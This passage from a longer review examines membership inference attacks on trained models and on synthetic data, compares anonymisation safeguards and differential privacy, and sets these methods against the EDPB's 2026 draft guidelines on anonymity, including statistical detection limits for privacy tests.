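Synthetic data generated without differential privacy did not protect outliers, because an attacker could infer with high confidence that they were in the training data. Differentially private generators hid the outliers but made the data significantly less useful. The researchers also found that no one could predict which patterns a generator would preserve, so an organisation could not know in advance which people would be protected or what information would be lost. They concluded that synthetic data offered no better balance between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation.

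Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, dispute this conclusion. They examined the code and report that the tests for non-members contained no outliers, so the attacker could succeed partly by recognising that a table contained an unusual person. When they added comparable outliers who were not members, the attack's success dropped significantly. This objection is weaker for someone like the 97-year-old woman, whom no other patient resembles. They also note that Stadler and colleagues tried k-anonymity only at *k* = 10. In their own tests on Texas hospital records, with several settings for each method, synthetic data gave the better balance of privacy and utility.

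The two groups also disagree about why the attack seemed to break the guarantees of the differentially private generators. Stadler and colleagues blame errors in the software and wrote corrected versions. Sarmin and colleagues blame the way the game was set up, because its member and non-member tables came from different distributions. A valid guarantee has to hold for every target, however unusual, so a lack of outliers among non-members would not be enough to break it. But the guarantee covers only tables that differ by one record, so an attack can appear to break it if the tables differ in other ways.

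A common alternative to testing privacy with attacks is to check that no synthetic record is too similar to a real one. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) presents an attack that reconstructs outliers, with all their attributes, from generators that rely on such checks. A hospital that uses partial synthesis should therefore not treat the distance between a real and a synthetic bill as proof of safety. Beyond that, the evidence applies only indirectly to partial synthesis, because the experiments generated every value.

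### The review of 13 attacks

In addition to C0, the condition on the data, Jebreel and colleagues set four conditions that an attack must meet at the same time to count as a real threat. They checked 61 pairs of attack and data set, covering 13 published attacks and the various data sets on which their inventors had tested them.

| Condition | Requirement | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| C1: no overfitting | Training accuracy at most 10 percentage points above test accuracy | 10 of 37 pairs with enough information |
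| C2: competitive model | Test accuracy no more than 5% below the best published result | 12 of 50 pairs with enough information |
| C3: reliable results | Some members found with almost no false positives, and a precision of at least 95% at a 10% prior | 16 of 61 pairs |
| C4: feasible cost | At most one additional model, a fairly simple decision rule and a limited number of queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

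No pair met all four criteria. Of the 37 models that could be checked for overfitting, 27 were overfitted, often by far more than 10 points. Only seven of the 37 met both C1 and C2.

Two attacks on MNIST models each met three of the four conditions. One required too many resources because it needed 50 additional models, and it identified only one member of the training set. The other required acceptable resources but was unreliable, with a precision of 66% even when the prior probability of membership was 50%.

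The review makes a strong case that published results exaggerate the risk to the average person in the training data of a well-trained model. Its broader conclusion, that membership attacks are a weak threat, depends more on its choice of thresholds.

Condition C4 rules out LiRA because it needs 32 to 256 shadow models. Training that many may be impractical for an outsider, but an organisation choosing a safeguard has the data, the training code and a reason to measure the worst-case risk. An auditor can use LiRA to find exposed records even if no attacker has the resources to run it. C4 is also based on the number of models, not what they cost to train. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues trained their Adult model in 46 seconds on a desktop computer, so 64 shadow models would take about 49 minutes. For a small model trained on tabular data, the attacker's main difficulty would be finding similar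 data.

**Competitiveness.** The review uses 99.5% as the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a model needs about 94.5% to pass C2. This threshold excludes a model with 94.09% accuracy and little overfitting, which Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues later presented as realistic. Many organisations use models well below the best published accuracy because they have less data or computing power.

At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a 10% prior, an attack has to detect at least 17% of members to reach 95% precision, but at 0.001% it has to detect only 0.17%. Whether an attack counts as reliable therefore depends partly on which false positive rate its inventors chose to report. LiRA reaches 95% precision on CIFAR-10, where the review uses its result at 0.001%, but not on shopping records, where the review uses its result at 0.1%.

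For 24 pairs, the review could not determine whether the model was overfitted. They are included among the pairs that did not meet all the conditions, but nobody has shown that the attacks would fail on a well-trained model.

The unprotected model from the canary experiment shows how much the thresholds matter. Its test accuracy was 94.1% with canaries in its training data, so its training accuracy was at most 5.9 points higher, and it passes C1. It misses C2 by less than half a point. At a 10% prior, a positive result would have a precision of 93.7% on random images, just short of C3, and 99.1% on canaries. On canaries, the attack would therefore fail to meet the four conditions only because of the narrow miss on C2 and the computation needed for 63 shadow models.

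### A test of all four safeguards

None of these studies compares sampling, l-diversity, partial synthesis and DP-SGD on the same task. Jebreel and colleagues recommended the first three but tested none of them. Goldsteen and colleagues tested k-anonymity, and Stadler and colleagues tested full synthesis. Brickell and Shmatikov measured accuracy on l-diverse tables but did not attack a trained model. The Forgotten by Design experiment, which gave exposed images less weight, started from a model that was only 70% accurate.

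A direct comparison would need a table of hospital or census records with clear quasi-identifiers and confidential values. It could follow the canary method:

1. **Choose the canaries.** Some should have rare quasi-identifiers, like the 97-year-old woman. Others should look ordinary but have an unpredictable confidential value, like the man in his forties with a bill of €300,000.
2. **Build 64 training sets.** Each canary goes into a random half of them.
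3. **Apply each safeguard afresh to every set.** This includes choosing which values to replace or which groups to merge, since those choices can also leak information.
4. **Train comparable models.** Every version should use the same remedies for overfitting, and the researchers should put as much effort into tuning DP-SGD as into the alternatives. They should test it both with a small ε and with one chosen only for accuracy.
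5. **Attack with full knowledge of the safeguard.** Against partial synthesis, for example, the attacker should try many possible bills and not only the real one.
6. **Measure the canaries, the average record and the untouched records separately.** The last group would show whether protecting some people had exposed others.
7. **Compare the safeguards at equal accuracy,** and report accuracy on rare cases as well as overall.

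For sampling, the researchers would also have to report the risk both to everyone in the hospital's records and to those who remain in the sample. They would need a separate test for l-diversity, to see whether an attacker can infer diagnoses more accurately for patients in the data than for similar people outside it, because a membership attack would miss what happens to the three men with diabetes.

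With 500 canaries, the 64 models would provide 16,000 tests on non-members for each safeguard. That is enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce about 16 false alarms. At the speeds Blanco-Justicia and colleagues report for the Adult data, training would take under an hour for most safeguards and about 14 hours for each DP-SGD setting.

Existing results suggest that partial synthesis would protect extreme values well if the hospital had found and replaced them. The man with the €300,000 bill would be a harder test, because the hospital would miss him if it only counted quasi-identifiers.

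## What counts as proof that people are protected

Even after a fair comparison of the safeguards, the hospital would still have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. In the European Union, the answer also affects whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies, because it covers personal data but not anonymous data. The hospital can share its model without following the GDPR if it can show that the model is anonymous. Otherwise, it must treat the model as personal data.

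### The European test for anonymity

On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. It invited comments until 30 October and had not published a final version by early December. Lawyers at Freshfields write in *Anonymous or not?* (2026) that the final version will probably keep the essence of the draft.

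Under the draft, data about people are anonymous if nobody can identify those people by means "reasonably likely to be used". Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. The likelihood of identification can be above zero, but it must be insignificant in reality.

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts alone don't identify anyone, so whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what else the institute could find out.

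An organisation can assess this in two ways. Under the *contextual approach*, it examines each party that might obtain the data or help identify people in them, such as colleagues, neighbours, journalists and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that these parties lack a motive, and does not accept a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal ban. Under the *simplified approach*, the organisation ignores the differences between parties and assumes that someone will be able to use any realistic method. The organisation may therefore treat anonymous data as personal, but it is less likely to overlook a capable attacker.

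Both approaches use the same three criteria. The wording of the second comes from *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

- *No Record Isolation*: the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can link a record to one in another data set that relates, "with certainty or high likelihood", to the same person.
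- *No Inference*: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data, and could not come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large.

Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous. If they fail one, the organisation must investigate whether the weakness would let someone single a person out.

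No Inference matters most for trained models, which usually have no rows to isolate or link. The EDPB treats a model as aggregated data that represent correlations in the original records, so an attacker who queries it is trying to draw an inference. Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) had already found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal that data. Authorities must therefore assess models case by case, though a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice cannot be anonymous.

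Before the EDPB's draft appeared, legal experts had disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Brännvall et al. report that Hamburg's data protection authority thinks large language models do not store personal data, while some scholars consider a model to be personal data if someone could realistically extract memorised details from it. Nobody can settle this by inspecting billions of parameters. The more practical question in the draft is whether the model would reveal as much about a person if that person's records had never been used to train it.

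### Comparing the output with and without one person

The EDPB describes three ways to find out whether an inference relies on a person's data. The best is to trace how someone would draw the inference. If the process is too opaque for that, the organisation can run the anonymisation or training process *A* on the original data *D* and on *D*′, a copy without that person's records, then compare *A*(*D*) with *A*(*D*′). If the original data no longer exist, it can try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

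The result is clear for the 97-year-old woman, because nobody could infer her bill without her record. For the three men with diabetes, it depends on the method. Suppose the hospital removes record 1, and the colleague considers every rate of diabetes among such men equally likely. Because the two remaining men both have diabetes, he would estimate a 75% chance that the removed man has it too. If he knew that the man's own record was in the table, he would be certain. The EDPB asks whether the two beliefs are "significantly different", enough that someone might act on the difference, but it sets no figure.

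Tracing the inference gives a firmer answer, because the colleague becomes certain through the man's own record. The EDPB gives a very similar example, in which counts of diagnoses by sex, birth year and shortened postcode reveal the diagnosis of a person known to be in the data.

The size of the group matters too. If the table contained 300 such men, all with diabetes, removing one would leave 299, and the colleague's estimate would still be 99.7%. By this comparison, almost the whole inference would come from other people's records, although the group would fail every version of l-diversity.

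Differential privacy directly limits the difference between *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D*′), where *D* and *D*′ differ only in one person's data. It therefore limits how much that data can change an observer's belief about any property of the person, not just whether they were in the training set. A membership inference attack is an attempt to detect the difference between *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D*′).

As Brännvall et al. point out, a guarantee covers every possible data set and person, which is more than the EDPB's comparison requires, while an attack tests one method on one property. Neither the guarantee nor the attack determines which change in belief is significant. The draft does not mention differential privacy, and Brännvall et al. know of no data protection authority that has set acceptable values of ε.

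The comparison is hard to carry out on a model because training is partly random. Two models trained on identical data will still differ, so a single pair of models proves little. Researchers can train shadow models to repeat the comparison many times. Another method, which needs less computation, is to set aside a random part of the records before training and check whether an attack can distinguish them from the records used. This tests many people at once but provides little evidence about any one of them.

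The hospital also has to run the test before it deletes the original data. If a patient asks for erasure after the model is released, and the records are already gone, nobody can repeat the comparison for that patient.

### What each safeguard can show

Suppose that the hospital applies each targeted safeguard to its table and then assesses the result against the three criteria.

**Sampling** cannot help with No Record Isolation, because this criterion considers only the data themselves, and sampling often makes the criterion harder to meet. If the hospital samples one of six similar men, his record becomes unique. The hospital would then have to show that this does not let anyone single him out, for example because five other men match the record and nobody knows who was sampled. The EDPB uses similar reasoning in an example where a research institute concludes that nobody likely to obtain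 its table would know whose records are in it. Sampling guarantees No Inference only for the people left out.

**l-diversity** addresses No Inference more directly. The EDPB is particularly concerned about cases where one value occurs in an "overwhelming number of matching records". The group with 98 diabetes cases among 100 patients would be a clear example, even though it satisfies distinct l-diversity. The hospital must also assume that attackers may know how it anonymised the data, so it would have to consider minimality attacks.

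Varied diagnoses do not prevent isolation either. The seven patients in the hospital's merged group still have seven different bills, so each record is unique. The hospital would need to record the bills less precisely, or show that nobody likely to see the table could use a bill to recognise a patient. Cohen and Nissim, whose formal work Brännvall et al. describe, proved that differential privacy protects against one version of singling out, while k-anonymity typically does not. They consider this protection necessary for anonymity but not sufficient.

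Partial synthesis can stop someone from inferring the woman's bill, and the hospital can check this by fitting the synthesiser once with her record and once without it. If the replacement bills are typically around €20,000 both times, they reveal little about her real bill. If they move towards €412,000 when her record is included, they leak information about it. Even if her bill is protected, her age would still isolate her record.

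Brännvall et al. show that, under the contextual approach, a model trained only on a treated table may not be anonymous, even if the table is anonymous for everyone who might obtain it. Suppose a company trains the model in a secure environment, where its staff cannot bring in outside data. The table may be anonymous for them, but the finished model may go to people who know more about the patients, so it needs its own assessment. The model also needs one if the developer starts from a pre-trained model that has memorised personal data from elsewhere.

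Conversely, a model may pass even if its training table fails. Differential privacy can help show this if ε is small and the guarantee covers all of a person's records. The targeted safeguards provide no such guarantee for a model trained on a failing table, so the hospital would have to test the model.

### Every person, or only certain inferences?

Under the EDPB's draft, a data set as a whole is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Some people may have more protection than others, but if anyone falls below this standard, the organisation must treat the entire data set as containing personal data, unless it handles the separate parts differently. The hospital could move the woman's record to a separate file, but it could not separate her influence from the rest of a trained model, so one exposed patient could bring the whole model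 under the GDPR.

Jebreel and colleagues count only unequivocal inferences as real privacy threats. The EDPB sets a lower standard, requiring enough confidence to distinguish a person and treat that person differently, but not perfect accuracy or absolute certainty. An insurer's 60% estimate could meet this standard if it relied on the person's own record. The data would not be anonymous just because the person could deny the inference.

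The two sides also disagree about how much time and cost limit attacks. Jebreel and colleagues justify their limit on additional models by citing the GDPR, which considers the time, cost and technology that identification requires. The EDPB thinks time and cost will rarely stop someone from using known techniques, although gathering the necessary outside information may be harder. It also counts techniques that a recipient could hire someone else to carry out. The EDPB's view seems more realistic for a small model trained on a table, because training dozens of shadow models may take less than an hour.

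The two agree more on other points. Both exclude inferences drawn from the general population, and the contextual approach, like Jebreel and colleagues' framework, considers what an attacker could plausibly know. The EDPB also accepts that an isolated success may be harmless if the attacker cannot recognise it. In its example, No Inference still holds when someone estimates the salaries of all employees in a large organisation and gets one right but cannot tell which.

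### Why a failed attack may prove little

Brännvall et al. distinguish three types of evidence for anonymity. *Formal* evidence, such as differential privacy, is a mathematical limit that holds against any attack if the software implements it correctly. *Empirical* evidence comes from attacking the output. *Indirect* evidence includes the model's size, how its developers trained it, and the gap between its performance on training data and new data.

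Indirect evidence is better for finding privacy risks than for proving that people are protected. A large gap between training and test performance shows that a model leaks information, but a few people may still be exposed when the gap is small. Brännvall et al. suggest using Jebreel and colleagues' conditions as an indirect check. That seems a good use for them, since a data set that passes would be a lower priority for testing but would not be considered proven safe.

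Empirical tests are also better at revealing leaks than at ruling them out. A successful attack reveals a leak unless it succeeded by chance or because the test was biased, but a failed attack may have failed because there is little to find, because it was too weak, or because the test examined the wrong records. The EDPB likewise wrote in Opinion 28/2024 that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

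Small choices in a test can change the result considerably. Brännvall et al. describe an experiment in which an attack on a fine-tuned language model detected 18.9% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection fell to 4.9% when the attacker trained the comparison model on similar data from another source. In their own work on an image model, an attack detected 12.9% of training records with 64 shadow models. With eight, it detected 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on how they estimated the variation in the models' outputs. A hospital that ran only the weakest version of the image-model attack could have reported about a fifth of the leakage that the strongest version found.

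Tests can also exaggerate a leak. Researchers sometimes collect non-members, the records a model wasn't trained on, after the model's release, and these may differ from the training records in obvious ways, such as their date. On eight published collections of this kind, a method that didn't use the model outperformed the membership attacks being tested. Setting aside random records before training avoids the problem.

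### Looking for a few people among 1,000

Brännvall et al. borrow the idea of a *detection limit* from laboratory measurement. A laboratory that finds no poison in a water sample should state the smallest amount it could have found, and they argue that anyone who runs a privacy test and finds no leak should do the same.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 training records with an attack that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the model leaks nothing, the attack will still flag one training record on average, with an 8.0% chance of flagging three or more and a 1.9% chance of flagging four or more. By the usual statistical standard of 5%, the hospital needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

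Now suppose that the model exposes a few patients, and that the attack detects every one of them. False alarms may add to the total. The chance of reaching four flags is:

| Exposed patients | Chance that the test reveals a leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

The test would usually miss two fully exposed patients. A real attack rarely detects everyone at risk. If it has a 50% chance of detecting each exposed patient, 12 patients must be exposed for the test to have a 95% chance of noticing the leak, and 67 must be exposed if the attack's chance is only 10%.

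Brännvall et al. express the detection limit as a share of records, because the number of exposed people in a given data set can vary. For an attack that finds every exposed person, they calculate a limit of 0.67%, or about seven people in 1,000. Testing more records lowers the share but raises the number of people:

| Training records tested | Flags needed | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% (about 7 people) |
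| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% (about 13 people) |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% (about 36 people) |

This is a serious problem for a rule that protects every person. A larger test gives the hospital a more precise average, but more exposed people can go unnoticed. Lowering the false positive rate helps, but even an attack with no false positives would have a limit of about three people in 1,000.

These figures also assume that the hospital knows the false positive rate exactly. If it estimates the rate from 1,000 other records and the attack flags one of them, the hospital needs seven flags among the training records instead of four.

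After the test, the hospital can calculate the largest leak that is still plausible given the result. If the attack flags one training record, the 95% upper limit is 4.7 expected flags. Subtracting the one expected by chance leaves 3.7, so nearly four patients could still be exposed to this attack, and more if it misses some of those at risk. Brännvall et al. recommend comparing this upper limit, rather than the best estimate, with the threshold the hospital chose in advance.

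They also recommend validating the attack on cases with a known leak. The developers of Anonymeter, a tool for testing synthetic data, did this by copying a known share of real records into a release and checking whether the measured risk rose accordingly. It generally did, but one of the tool's three attacks failed the check on two data sets. For a model, the hospital could use canaries that resemble the 97-year-old woman. If the attack cannot find them, its failure to find her is little evidence that she is protected. Even if it finds them all, the hospital can conclude that she is protected only by assuming that the canaries are as easy to detect as she is.

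### Should the rules be looser?

Jebreel and colleagues consider membership attacks weak, so they call the accuracy lost to differential privacy and similar defences "disproportionate and unwarranted". If regulators accepted that only unequivocal inferences matter, many more models would count as anonymous. Hospitals could share these models more easily, and fewer developers would add noise that might lead to missed diagnoses.

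The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to reflect a 2025 court ruling that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. Stephenson Harwood reports that the EDPB opposed the change, and Freshfields expected no amendment before late 2026 or early 2027. The proposal addresses whose knowledge counts in deciding whether data is personal, but not how certain an inference must be.

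The argument about accuracy is stronger against compulsory differential privacy than against the EDPB's standard. A hospital whose model fails that standard can still use it under the GDPR, without adding noise, if it treats the model as personal data. It might keep the parameters private and answer queries only from approved users. This limits sharing but need not make the model less accurate.

A standard that requires certainty would also leave people unprotected against an insurer or employer who acts on probabilities. Mistakes would be hard to correct, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. An attack that gives uncertain results today may improve, and the EDPB expects organisations to consider foreseeable advances in technology before they release anything.

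The best argument for changing the rules is that organisations may be unable to prove that they comply. The EDPB gives no number for an insignificant likelihood, and the usual tests cannot show that the likelihood is insignificant for a single person. This could discourage a hospital from sharing even a simple model, such as a regression with a handful of coefficients fitted to data from several thousand patients. Brännvall et al. ask whether indirect evidence could be enough. Regulators could answer that question and say which values of ε they accept, while still requiring that every patient be protected.
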